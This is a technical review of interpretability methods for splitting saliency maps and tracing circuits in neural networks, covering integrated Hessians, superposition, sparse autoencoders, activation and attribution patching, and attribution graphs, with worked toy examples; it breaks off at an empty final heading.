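Suppose a saliency map for "fire engine" highlights a red wheel. The network may use the wheel's shape, its colour or both, but the map gives each pixel a single score. Splitting that score can mean finding out whether the inputs contribute separately to the output, so that the effect of one pixel does not depend on another. It can also mean finding out whether separate parts of the network carry the wheel's shape and its colour. Answering one question does not answer the other, because the effects of pixels can depend on each other even in a network whose internal parts make contributions that add up to the output.

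### Inputs that act together

Take two functions at the input (2, 3), with a baseline of (0, 0):

f(x) = x1·x2 and g(x) = 1.5·x1 + x2

Both functions output 6. At a fraction α of the way from the baseline to the input, the gradient of f is (3α, 2α), which averages (1.5, 1) over the whole line. The gradient of g is (1.5, 1) everywhere. Multiplying by the input gives integrated gradients of (3, 3) for both functions. Yet each input contributes 3 on its own only in g, because f is zero whenever either input is zero.

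The mixed second derivative, ∂²f/∂x1∂x2, measures how fast the gradient for one input changes as the other input changes. It distinguishes the two functions because it is 1 for f and 0 for g. The plain gradient also differs, (3, 2) for f and (1.5, 1) for g, but it cannot reveal the interaction. For example, 3·x1 + 2·x2 − 6 has the same output and gradient as f at (2, 3), but its inputs do not interact.

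Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, turn the second derivative into a score for every pair of inputs. Their method, integrated Hessians, applies integrated gradients to its own result, to find how much input j contributed to the score of input i. With a baseline of zero, the score for two different inputs is

Γ_ij(x) = x_i x_j × ∫∫ αβ ∂²f(αβx)/∂x_i∂x_j dα dβ, with α and β both running from 0 to 1

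For f, the second derivative is always 1 and the average of αβ is 1/4, so the pair's score is 2 × 3 × 1/4 = 1.5. Subtracting this from each input's original score of 3 leaves 1.5 as that input's separate effect. The pair counts twice, once in each order, so the four numbers add up to 6. For g, the pair's score is 0 and each input's separate effect is 3.

This division is partly a convention, since it gives x1 a separate effect of 1.5 in f even though x1 alone leaves the output at zero. The Shapley interaction index, which comes from game theory, compares outputs directly. With two inputs it is

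f(2, 3) − f(2, 0) − f(0, 3) + f(0, 0) = 6 − 0 − 0 + 0 = 6

For g, the difference is 6 − 3 − 3 + 0 = 0. With more inputs, the index averages this difference over every subset of the other inputs, so the computation needed for an exact result grows exponentially. Janizek and colleagues estimated that even a version using 200 random samples would need about 1,000 hours to score all pairs among 500 inputs for 1,000 examples.

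ReLU networks pose a problem for second derivatives, which are zero everywhere except at the kinks. Janizek and colleagues therefore replace ReLU with a smooth approximation, softplus, without retraining the network:

softplus(u) = (1/b) log(1 + exp(bu))

A larger b brings the curve closer to ReLU. (The preprint has a minus sign in the exponent, which would make the curve fall as u rises.) The result can depend on the amount of smoothing. Network A outputs 2 at (2, 1), 0 with x1 alone and 1 with x2 alone, so its Shapley interaction is 2 − 0 − 1 = 1. But the line from (0, 0) to (2, 1) meets a kink only at its starting point, and the integrated Hessians score for the pair shrinks towards zero as b grows.

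In a simulated task with ten inputs, where the label was a sum of 20 pairwise interactions, integrated Hessians found the strongest pairs faster than three of the four rival methods. According to the paper's text, the method also beat the fourth, the estimated Shapley index, but that index is an exception in the figure caption. Interactions can also explain differences between models. A transformer rated "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2 per cent confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A simpler convolutional network rated the same sentence as negative with 97.6 per cent confidence and had mostly negative interactions, such as the one between "movie" and "bad".

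Interaction scores say more about the function than a single map does, but they are still scores of the function. Networks A and B have the same interactions, and they remain identical even after the switch to softplus. The function f can also have a tidy interior. Since

x1·x2 = (x1 + x2)²/4 − (x1 − x2)²/4,

a network could compute the two squares in separate hidden units and subtract one from the other. At (2, 3) those units hold 6.25 and 0.25. The inputs are inseparable, while the internal parts contribute separately.

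### Three features in two hidden units

The simplest way to separate the wheel's shape from its colour would be to look at the hidden units one by one. This works only if each unit stands for one feature. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, showed how a network can store more features than it has hidden units, an arrangement called superposition. Their toy model squeezes a list of features x into a shorter list of hidden values h, then tries to recover it:

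h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Three equally important features in two hidden units form a triangle, with their directions 120 degrees apart:

- wheel shape: (1, 0)
- red: (−0.5, 0.87)
- fur: (−0.5, −0.87)

If only the wheel shape is present, the hidden values are (1, 0). Their dot products with the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, so the model recovers the feature perfectly (taking b as zero). If shape and red are both present, the model recovers each as 0.5. If all three features are present, the directions cancel, the hidden values are (0, 0) and the model recovers none of them. Superposition is therefore useful only when features rarely occur together.

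When five features of differing importance were usually present, the trained toy model represented the two most important in a hidden dimension each and left out the rest. When each feature was absent 90 per cent of the time, the model represented all five, with their directions forming a pentagon. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026), which uses equally important features, describes a partial phase between these extremes, in which directions already overlap but the model still leaves some features out. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes the same trade-off using the table of overlaps, WᵀW, whose off-diagonal entries grow as compression increases. These entries are all −0.5 when three features form a triangle. Elhage and colleagues consider it very unclear how much of this applies to real networks.

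Superposition makes a saliency map harder to split. Suppose one position in a picture shows a red wheel. The two hidden values there are (0.5, 0.87), the sum of a direction for red and a direction for wheel, and the gradient of the class logit with respect to them is (2, 0). Multiplying each value by its gradient and adding the products gives the position's score.

| How one splits the score | Parts | Total |
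|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 1 | 1 |
| By hidden unit | 1 and 0 | 1 |
| By feature | shape 2, red −1, fur 0 | 1 |

A feature's contribution to the score is its strength times the gradient along its direction. The wheel's shape counts strongly for the class and its colour counts against it, but the ordinary map adds the two together and shows a mildly positive patch. Splitting the score by hidden unit doesn't separate the features, because all three involve the first unit, so a useful split has to follow the features' own directions.

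### Splitting by channel

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) uses the network's own channels as the components. Its method, concept relevance propagation (CRP), runs ordinary LRP from the class down to a hidden layer, sets the relevance of every channel but one to zero, and continues down to the pixels. Because LRP passes relevance down in proportion, the separate channel maps add up to the ordinary map. Splitting network A's map at (2, 1) by hidden unit gives (2, 1) and (−2, 1), while network B's map comes entirely through its direct connection. The split maps therefore distinguish two networks that have the same ordinary map.

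A map of one channel shows where that channel matters but not what it stands for. To find that out, Achtibat and colleagues collect the photographs in which the channel was most relevant to a prediction, rather than those that activated it most. For the northern flicker, a woodpecker, the ordinary map highlighted mainly the head. The split maps attributed the prediction to channels that the researchers named "dots", "red spot" and "black eyes", and the dotted plumage contributed most.

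Activation and relevance can differ greatly. Four channels in one network all responded to buttons, so an activation map would have made them look redundant. But for a photograph of a remote control, the two that preferred round buttons had positive relevance, while one that preferred keyboard keys had negative relevance. For a laptop, the signs were nearly reversed.

Achtibat and colleagues also tested the effect of removing some channels. In an ImageNet photograph of a safe, the heatmap highlighted a watermark across the middle. They set the 20 channels most relevant to the watermark to zero, one after another, and found that these channels contributed to the classification but did not decide it. One of the channels also responded to watermarks in pictures of whistles, mops and can openers, and to a puma's whiskers and spiders' webs. "Thin white strokes" describes this channel better than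 "watermark detector", though a channel in superposition could also respond to such a mixture without any common property.

In a user study, people had to tell whether a black border around a photograph had affected a prediction. Each explanation method had its own group of 25 participants.

| Method | Effect present, correctly detected | Effect absent, correctly rejected |
|---|---|---|
| CRP with example photographs | 89.1% | 72.6% |
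| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent. People who saw integrated gradients did worst and reported the highest confidence. The CRP group also saw example photographs, which may account for some of its lead. The participants knew which artefact to look for, so the study shows that split maps help people spot a known shortcut. It doesn't test whether each channel holds one concept. Achtibat and colleagues assume it does "for simplicity", but say that sets of channels generally encode concepts together.

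### Splitting by direction

Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, drop the assumption and search for the directions instead. They rotate a layer's hidden values into new coordinates and straight back again. This leaves the network's output unchanged but allows them to measure the relevance that passes through each group of coordinates. If a is the list of hidden values and c the network's response to each of them (for gradient × input, c is the gradient), the relevance of group k is

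R_k = (U_kᵀa) · (U_kᵀc)

Here the columns of U_k are the directions in the group. *Principal relevant component analysis* chooses the directions that carry the most relevance on average. *Disentangled relevant subspace analysis* (DRSA) divides the whole layer into several groups, favouring divisions in which each group is highly relevant for some images and avoiding groups with little relevance. With four groups, DRSA divided a network's evidence for "basketball" into the court, the players' clothes, their faces and the ball.

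The result depends on the choice of directions, as network A shows. At (2, 1) its hidden values are (3, 1) and its response is (1, −1).

| Directions | First component | Second component | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The hidden units themselves | 3 | −1 | 2 |
| Rotated by 45 degrees | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Chosen for the most relevance at this input | 3.24 | −1.24 | 2 |

With the hidden units as components, two parts oppose each other. After the 45-degree rotation, the component that tracks only x2 has all the relevance, and the one that tracks only x1 has none. Every row is arithmetically correct and conserves the total relevance.

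To compare ways of dividing a layer into components, Chormai and colleagues drew a map for each of four components, removed the top patches of all four maps together, and measured how fast the class score fell. A lower number means a faster fall, which is better.

| Components, with LRP maps | VGG-16 | NFNet | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary map | 5.97 | 3.75 | 3.60 |
| Four random subspaces | 4.07 | 3.39 | 3.23 |
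| Four subspaces, ignoring the network's response | 3.20 | 1.96 | 2.40 |
| Four DRSA subspaces | 2.81 | 1.96 | 2.16 |

DRSA had the best score on VGG-16, but random subspaces achieved about 60 per cent of its improvement over a single map. On NFNet, using the network's response made no difference. Components also score higher on the test when they highlight different places. A wheel's shape and its colour occupy the same pixels, so separating them, even perfectly, would not raise a method's score.

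### Splitting by factorization

*CRAFT*, by Fel, Picard and colleagues (2022), looks for recurring patterns in the hidden values of many image crops. The researchers take all the photographs that the network assigns to a class, cut crops from them, and record the hidden values at one layer in a table A with a row for each crop. They then approximate the table by a product of two smaller ones with no negative entries:

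A ≈ UWᵀ

Each column of W is a concept, and each row of U lists how much of every concept a crop contains. To measure a concept's importance, the method multiplies the amounts in U by random numbers between 0 and 1, feeds the result to the rest of the network, and calculates what share of the output's variance remains, on average, when all the other concepts are held fixed. This share, the total Sobol index, includes the concept's interactions with others, so the indices can add up to more than 1. For example, if the output were the product of two such random numbers, each would have an index of 4/7. The method then differentiates through the factorization to draw a heatmap for each concept.

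In one example from the CRAFT paper, a network labelled a photograph of an astronaut on the moon "shovel". An ordinary heatmap showed only which parts of the image influenced the label. CRAFT identified the two most influential concepts as "dirt" and what looked like ski trousers, which people often wear while shovelling snow.

Fel and colleagues tested whether explanations are useful by measuring how well people could predict a network's answers on new images after studying examples with explanations. A score of 1 means these people predicted no better than people who had no explanations.

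| Method | Husky or wolf | Leaves | Two kinds of fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| ACE, an earlier concept method | 1.15 | 1.05 | 0.78 |
| CRAFT | 1.53 | 1.15 | 0.87 |

CRAFT helped people greatly on the husky task, where the network had a known bias, but on leaves it helped hardly more than a gradient map. On foxes, people did worse with it than without any explanation. In a separate test, 36 machine-learning experts saw five crops at a time and picked the one that did not belong in 70 per cent of cases, compared with 20 per cent for guessing. So the concepts are coherent to people, which is evidence of plausibility. Removing concepts in order of their Sobol indices lowered the class score faster than removing them in TCAV's order. This supports Sobol indices as a measure of importance, though both rankings used the same factorization.

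Fel and colleagues mention in passing that the factorization is generally not unique. Suppose two crops have hidden values (2, 1) and (1, 2). If the concepts are (1, 0) and (0, 1), each crop is a mixture of both. If the concepts are (2, 1) and (1, 2), each crop contains only one concept. Both factorizations have no negative entries and reproduce the hidden values exactly, so they give the same output and the reconstruction provides no reason to prefer either one.

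### Splitting with a sparse autoencoder

None of these methods can fully undo superposition. Rotating two hidden units gives at most two directions, and a factorization normally has fewer concepts than hidden units. A sparse autoencoder allows more directions than dimensions by assuming that only a few are in use at any time. In a common version, an encoder turns the hidden values h into a long list of non-negative strengths s, and a decoder adds up the corresponding dictionary items:

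s = ReLU(Eh + e), ĥ = Ds + d

Training adjusts the encoder and the dictionary D to minimize ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ s_k. The first term measures reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the total strength of the items in use.

An autoencoder whose dictionary contains the triangle's three directions can represent the red wheel, (0.5, 0.87), with strengths of (1, 1, 0). It could also use (2, 2, 1) or (1.5, 1.5, 0.5), because equal amounts of all three directions cancel. The penalty makes it use (1, 1, 0), which correctly includes shape and red but not fur. Multiplying each strength by the gradient along its direction then splits the position's score into 2 and −1, as in the earlier table.

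*SALVE* (2025) draws a Grad-CAM-style map for each dictionary item. In a vision transformer, the map for an item associated with the class "church" highlighted the church, and the map for one associated with "English springer" highlighted the dog. This is weaker evidence that the items are meaningful than *SALVE* claims when it calls it strong, because an ordinary map for the class would probably highlight the same objects.

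Many researchers interpret a sparse autoencoder feature by looking at the image patches where it is most active. Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, point out that attention mixes information from the whole image, so the active patch may not be what caused the activity. They used an attribution method to trace each feature's activation back to the input, and the resulting maps often differed from the activation maps. One feature that seemed to respond to an open mouth also needed eyes and a nose. Inserting the patches that their maps ranked highest restored a feature's activity better than inserting the most active patches. This is good evidence about what triggers a feature, but it doesn't show whether the network uses the feature.

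*Faithful Attention Attribution in Vision Transformers for Chest X-Ray Interpretation* (Šula, 2026) uses dictionary items to improve an ordinary map made from attention weights and their gradients. For each patch, the method multiplies each item's strength by the gradient along that item and adds up the products. It then uses the sum to strengthen or weaken the patch in the map. On chest X-rays, endoscopy images and natural photographs, this improved a correlation-based measure of faithfulness by 9.7 to 43 per cent and a pixel-removal score by 1.8 to 10.8 per cent.

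These gains don't show that the items correspond to separate concepts. With γ for the gradient with respect to the hidden values and d_k for the k-th item, the sum for a patch is

Σ_k s_k (d_k · γ) = γ · Σ_k s_k d_k

Apart from the constant d, the right-hand side is the gradient multiplied by the reconstructed hidden values. Any other dictionary with the same reconstruction would give the same sum, whatever its items meant. The improvement could come from simply using the hidden values, or from the reconstruction leaving out noise. A test of the concepts themselves would need to keep the products separate rather than add them up.

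### Whether the components belong to the network

The sparsity penalty can make an autoencoder merge features that the network stores separately. In the triangle example, the autoencoder could add a fourth item, "red wheel", in the direction (0.5, 0.87). It would then represent a red wheel with this one item at strength 1, which reduces the penalty from 2 to 1. If red wheels are common, training will favour this item, and the split map will have a single "red wheel" component instead of separate components for colour and shape.

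Sharkey and colleagues describe this problem, called composition, and two others. In feature splitting, a larger dictionary breaks one item into several narrower ones. In absorption, a general item such as "wheel" stops responding in cases that a more specific item already covers. Researchers disagree about whether splitting is a fault, since "wheel" and "bicycle wheel" may both be reasonable descriptions at different levels of detail. The training data also affects which items an autoencoder learns. Those trained on chats had good items for a chatbot's refusal of harmful requests, which those trained on general text mostly lacked.

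Sometimes the network itself merges features. When two features nearly always occurred together and the toy models of Elhage and colleagues lacked room to store both separately, the models stored only their sum. So if every wheel in the training photographs is red, a component that combines shape and colour may accurately describe the network.

A dictionary also captures hidden values incompletely. Sharkey and colleagues report that when researchers replaced hidden values in GPT-4 with reconstructions from a dictionary of 16 million items, its predictions became as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power. A linear formula could predict much of the missing part from the hidden values, so it was not just noise. A map split into dictionary items would miss whatever the network does with that part.

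Some features may not be single directions. A network that stores the day of the week as a point on a circle, for example, needs two directions, and neither has a meaning alone. An autoencoder might assign a separate item to each of the seven days. A map split by item would then hide the order of the days, which the network might use to work out what day comes after Sunday. Sharkey and colleagues think the claim that every feature is one-dimensional has been refuted, although many features seem to be close to linear.

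The easiest check is to repeat the decomposition with a different random seed, dictionary size or sample of images. A component that disappears after such a change probably reflects the method more than the network. A component that remains may still result from a bias common to all the runs, such as a bias toward sparse combinations. It should also be absent when the network's weights are random, since sparse autoencoders find components that are easy to describe even in such networks.

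Setting a component to zero is a stronger check, but it does not always identify a single decomposition. In network A at (2, 1), zeroing either hidden unit changes the output by exactly the relevance in the first row of the table. Zeroing either component of the 45-degree rotation also changes the output by exactly that component's relevance, because the output is a weighted sum of the hidden values. The better argument for the hidden units is that ReLU acts on each of them separately. Moving the input from (2, 1) to (1, 2) switches off the second unit and leaves the first at 3, whereas both rotated components change. Elhage and colleagues call such coordinates a *privileged basis*. The vectors that pass between layers in a transformer have no such basis, so identifying a component there would require showing that earlier weights write to a particular direction and later weights read from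 it.

For the red wheel, a convincing experiment would vary shape and colour independently, including combinations that are rare in the training data. A shape component should respond to wheels of every colour but not to red squares. Removing it should impair the network's use of shape but not of colour, and removing the colour component should do the reverse. Adding the shape component where there is no wheel should make the network respond as if there were one. If a different decomposition predicted all these results equally well, the experiment would not show which one describes the network's own parts.

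## Attribution to internal parts, checked by intervention

Backpropagation computes how fast the output changes with each hidden value before it computes how fast the output changes with each pixel. Researchers who keep those intermediate gradients have a saliency map of the network's interior, with a score for each hidden unit, attention head or connection. They can check a score by changing the corresponding part and running the rest of the network.

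### Activation patching

The standard check, activation patching, uses two inputs. A researcher runs the network on both and stores the hidden values from the second, the reference input, then repeats the first run with one part's hidden value replaced by that part's stored value. The resulting change in the output is that part's effect. The network does produce the replacement value on the reference input, but that value may never occur alongside the other values in the first run.

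Patching can distinguish networks A and B even though their gradient maps are identical. Suppose the first input is (2, 1) and the reference is (1, 2). In A, the second hidden unit is 1 on the first input and 0 on the reference, and patching in the 0 raises the output from 2 to 3. In B, the second hidden unit is 0 on the first input and 1 on the reference, and patching in the 1 lowers the output from 2 to 1.

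For language models, the most studied test is indirect object identification. A model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" and should continue with "Mary". The reference prompt might swap the names, and the usual output measure is the difference between the logits of "Mary" and "John".

The reference prompt determines what the experiment can detect. A head that registers only that a name should come next does the same thing in both prompts, so patching it changes nothing, even if the model could not do the task without it. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) point out in *MIB*, a benchmark for such methods, that replacing a name with a random one also changes the task, because the model then has to choose the right name over a random name instead of over "John".

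Each patch needs its own run of the network, so testing every part of a large network takes too much computation. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) count 2.7 billion neurons to patch for a single 1,024-token prompt in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, counting each neuron separately at each token position.

### Attribution patching

Attribution patching estimates all these effects at once, by assuming that the output responds to each hidden value in a straight line:

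estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∂m/∂a

Here a is the hidden value in the first run, a′ is its value on the reference input, and m is the output measure. The calculation is the same as gradient × input, with the reference value as the baseline. Two forward passes give the values and one backward pass gives the gradients for every part of the network.

The estimate is good as long as no unit switches on or off between a and a′. In network A, let u be x1 − x2, the input to the second hidden unit before ReLU.

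| Value of u, first run → patched | True change in output | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 → 2 | −1 | −1 |
| 1 → −1 | +1 | +2 |
| −1 → 1 | −1 | 0 |

In the first row, the unit stays on and the estimate is exact. In the second, the unit switches off halfway, but the estimate assumes a constant slope, so it is twice the true effect. In the third, the unit is off at the start, so its gradient is zero and the estimate misses the effect. Scoring the unit after ReLU instead of before it would avoid both errors, because A's output is a weighted sum of the post-ReLU values. Kramár and colleagues score neurons after the activation function for much the same reason.

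Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applied the estimate to the connections between attention heads and feed-forward blocks, and kept the highest-scoring ones. They compared the result with circuits that earlier researchers had worked out for three tasks. On two of the tasks, attribution patching recovered those circuits better than ACDC, an automated method that tests connections by actually patching them. Syed, Rager and Conmy acknowledge that the earlier circuits are imperfect.

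The estimates nevertheless predicted the true patching effects poorly, accounting for only 27 per cent of their variation in a small model that completes Python documentation. Syed and colleagues took the slope of the best-fitting line, 0.53, to mean that attribution patching makes effects look about twice as large as they are. But the slope may reflect scatter, because an R² of 0.27 means a correlation of 0.52, which produces a slope of about that size even when the estimates and the true effects have the same spread. A few connections were clearly overestimated, however.

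Some output measures also make the method useless. One common measure, the divergence between the patched model's predictions and the original ones, is at its minimum of zero before any patch. Its gradient there is therefore zero, so every part gets a score of zero.

### Why estimates miss important parts

Kramár and colleagues traced the worst misses to two causes. One is saturation in softmax. Suppose a head splits its attention between two positions whose match scores differ by 6, so that the first has a weight of 0.9975. Patching the query reduces the difference to 0 and the weight to 0.5, a fall of 0.498. But the slope of softmax at the starting point is only about 0.0025, so the gradient estimate is a fall of 0.015. They fix this by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using gradients only for the rest of the network.

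The other cause is cancellation, as with x1 in network A. Suppose a neuron raises the output by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, for a true effect of 1. If the estimate of the indirect effect is 10 per cent too large, the estimated total is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1. Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the magnitudes of the resulting estimates, so the opposing effects don't cancel in every estimate.

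The method with both corrections is called AtP*. In tests on Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, plain attribution patching found the most important parts with less computation than the other shortcuts tested, such as patching random groups of parts, and AtP* missed fewer of them. Kramár and colleagues recommend using the estimates only for screening, then patching the parts with the highest scores. Patching exposes false alarms, but a part that wrongly scores near zero would not be selected for this check. To limit this risk, they patch random subsets of the remaining parts and calculate how large a missed effect could still be.

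*Relevance patching* replaces the gradient used in attribution patching with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). In *RelP*, Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues (2025) chose rules that treat attention weights and normalization factors as constants, as CP-LRP does. The rules also hold constant the factor by which a smooth activation function scales its input. The researchers compared both estimates with real patching in eight models, using 100 pairs of prompts from the name task. On the feed-forward outputs of GPT-2 Large, the correlation with the true effects was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for relevance patching.

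The improvement was greatest for feed-forward outputs and for the vectors that pass between layers. It may be smaller for attention because rules that hold the attention weights constant should give a zero score to any head that acts only by changing where later heads attend.

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, keep the gradient but add the next term of the approximation:

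estimated effect = g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is a′ − a, g is the gradient and H is the matrix of second derivatives. If the output is a² and a goes from 1 to 2, the gradient predicts a rise of 2, and the second term adds the missing 1. (The second term is zero in a ReLU network such as A, but most language models use smooth functions.)

The second derivatives have to describe the whole network downstream of the patch. Zhang and Wang found almost no correlation (0.04) between this downstream curvature and the curvature of the patched neuron's own activation function. A correction based on the neuron alone produced errors above 750 per cent, which was worse than no correction.

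They tested 14 combinations of model and task, using the five parts with the largest true effects in each. Plain attribution patching had an average error of 7 to 69 per cent of the range of true effects. The correction lowered the error by 4 to 92 per cent in 13 combinations, but more than doubled it in the other, where the patch was too large for the formula. In GPT-2, a head known to detect repeated words ranked seventh by true effect, 27th by plain attribution patching and 12th after the correction.

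On questions of fact, errors stayed above 30 per cent with every method, including integrated gradients taken along the path from a to a′. By completeness, the integrated gradients scores should converge on the true effect as the number of steps grows. Errors of 32 to 64 per cent after ten steps suggest a cause other than curvature, perhaps that the estimate and the patch measure different things.

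The other difficulty is compute. The correction takes two backward passes for each head and prompt, by Zhang and Wang's count, while patching the head takes one forward pass and gives the exact answer. It therefore seems more efficient to patch the suspect heads, as Kramár and colleagues do, than to correct their estimates.

### Which rule finds the best circuits

A rule can estimate individual effects well and still choose a poor circuit. Mueller and colleagues test circuits as wholes. They leave the circuit's connections alone, patch all the others with values from the reference prompt, and calculate

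faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(nothing)) / (m(model) − m(nothing))

where "nothing" is the model with every part patched. If the full model prefers "Mary" by 4 logits, the fully patched model prefers "John" by 4 and the circuit prefers "Mary" by 2, the faithfulness is (2 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.75. To avoid depending on one circuit size, they repeat this for ten sizes, from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the connections, and measure the area between the faithfulness curve and 1. A score of 0 is best.

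The table gives scores for three of the 11 combinations of model and task, and the average over all 11 for methods that could run on every one.

| Method | Names, GPT-2 | Names, Qwen-2.5 | Easy science questions, Llama-3.1 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random circuits | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.72 |
| Real patching, one connection at a time | 0.02 | 0.49 | – | – |
| Attribution patching of connections | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
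| Integrated gradients, varying the input | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| Integrated gradients, varying hidden values | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| Attribution patching of whole components | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.39 |

Mueller and colleagues conclude that integrated gradients on connections, in the version that varies the input, finds the best circuits on average. Hanna and colleagues introduced this version in 2024. It moves the model's input from one prompt to the other in a few steps and averages the gradient at each connection along the way. It also led on a second score, which rewards only parts that support the right answer. But on the score in the table, its lead over plain attribution patching, which uses a single gradient, comes entirely from the name task on Qwen-2.5. Over the other ten combinations, plain attribution patching does slightly better, averaging 0.068 against 0.073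 for integrated gradients.

Choosing connections instead of whole components makes a much larger difference than choosing between those two rules. This is partly because including a component adds all its outgoing connections to the benchmark's size count.

Real patching measures each connection's effect exactly, but it did not always find the best circuit. Mueller and colleagues trained a model to contain a known circuit, then tested how well each method separated the circuit's connections from the others. Real patching scored 0.28, worse than the 0.5 expected by chance, while the two versions of integrated gradients scored 0.71 and 0.81. The researchers suggest that real patching may have done worse because it used fewer examples and tested each connection separately.

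A network with a spare pathway shows how separate tests can fail. Let two hidden units be 1 on the first input and 0 on the reference, and let the output be

1 − ReLU(1 − h1 − h2)

| | h1 | h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| h1 patched | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 patched | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Both patched | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Patching either unit alone has no effect, so both appear irrelevant. Attribution patching also gives both a score of zero because the output is flat at (1, 1). Integrated gradients that vary the input lower both units together. The gradient is 1 over half the path, so each unit is assigned half of the output. Patching in the opposite direction, by starting with the reference run and restoring only h1, raises the output from 0 to 1, so h1 seems to produce all of it.

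Trained transformers have a subtler form of redundancy. Kramár and colleagues note that when a researcher patches one component, later components can change their behaviour to compensate. The patch then correctly measures what the whole network does after the change, but understates what the patched component contributed before the change.

The choice of rule also depends on whether a researcher wants connections or components. Zhang and Wang found that GIM, a gradient method designed for finding connections, did significantly worse than plain attribution patching at scoring individual heads on 12 of 13 tasks. Relevance patching appeared after *MIB*. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared it with integrated gradients on circuits of dictionary features for subject–verb agreement and found that the two were about equally faithful, but relevance patching needed less computation. *Findings of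 the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that in a later competition on the *MIB* benchmark, combining several methods and discarding parts with unstable effects worked particularly well.

### Attribution graphs

A circuit of heads and feed-forward blocks shows which parts matter but not what they represent. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic combined attribution with a learned dictionary of features to trace how a model reaches one prediction. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen et al.) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al.) applies it to the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku.

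The researchers first train a replacement model, in which a large set of features, only a few active at a time, replaces the feed-forward blocks. Each feature takes the vector at one layer as input and can add to the feed-forward output at that layer and every later one. For each prompt, the researchers then freeze the attention weights and normalization factors at their values in the original run. They add an error term wherever the features fail to reproduce a block's output, to make up the difference.

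Suppose a block outputs 5, and two features account for 3 and 1 of it, leaving an error term of 1. If this output feeds into a later feature with a weight of 0.5, the two features contribute 1.5 and 0.5 to that feature's input, and the error contributes 0.5. These three contributions are edges in the attribution graph. With attention frozen, the input to every feature is a weighted sum of earlier features, word vectors and error terms, so the edges into a feature add up exactly to its input, apart from constants. The researchers remove weak edges and manually group features with related meanings.

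Because of its error terms, the replacement model reproduces the original output exactly on that prompt even if its features are poor, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. To test the graph, the researchers change features in the original model. When Claude names the capital of the state containing Dallas, the graph passes from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to "Austin". Replacing the Texas features with features for California made the model answer "Sacramento". This supports the claim that the model uses the state as an intermediate step, which no map of the words in the prompt could establish.

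Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published are successes. A path that reaches an error term ends there, because the graph doesn't show where the error came from. Freezing attention also hides how the model computes where to attend. For an induction head, a graph could show information moving from "sat" to the prediction, but not how the head found "sat", which is most of what the head does.

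### Several circuits for one behaviour

An intervention can confirm a circuit without ruling out others. In the network with the spare pathway, a circuit containing only h1 gives an output of 1 when everything else is patched, so its faithfulness is 1. A circuit containing only h2 also has a faithfulness of 1, although the two share no hidden unit. Requiring the smallest circuit does not decide between them, since each has one unit, and the full network uses neither route alone.

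In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux and colleagues (2025) found the same thing in small networks trained to compute simple logical functions. The networks contained many circuits that reproduced their behaviour, and one circuit could fit several incompatible accounts of what it computed. They could show this because the networks were small enough to search exhaustively, which is impossible for a large language model. A later paper from the same group, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, treats this lack of a unique answer as one reason why the field is prone to false discoveries and its findings vary so much.

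Researchers can run a stricter test by proposing an algorithm and checking whether each of its variables corresponds to something in the network. Mueller and colleagues give the example of adding 17 and 25 by carrying the one. They run the model on 30 + 47, which needs no carry, and copy the hidden features thought to hold the carry into the run on 17 + 25. If those features hold the carry, the model should answer 32 instead of 42. With directions trained specifically to pass this test, Llama-3.1 gave the predicted wrong answer in at most 65 per cent of cases and Gemma-2 in at most 35 per cent, so the models may not use this algorithm, or may not store the carry in this form. Features from sparse autoencoders were no better than plain hidden units in tests of this kind.

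A high score would still depend on how flexible the mapping from variables to hidden values is. Sutter and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under mild assumptions, an unrestricted mapping can align any network with any algorithm. They also trained flexible mappings on language models with random weights. These models cannot do indirect object identification, yet the mappings passed the intervention test on that task perfectly. Different prompts can remain distinguishable inside a random network, so a sufficiently powerful mapping can compute the answer itself and write back hidden values that produce it.

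This does not invalidate ordinary patching, which copies a value unchanged and so uses no mapping that could do the computing. It also does not invalidate interventions whose mappings are too simple to perform the task. Sutter and colleagues' result means that a claim about a network's algorithm needs an assumption about how the network stores its variables, for instance as directions, and that the intervention cannot test the claim independently of this assumption.

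### Priorities in 2026

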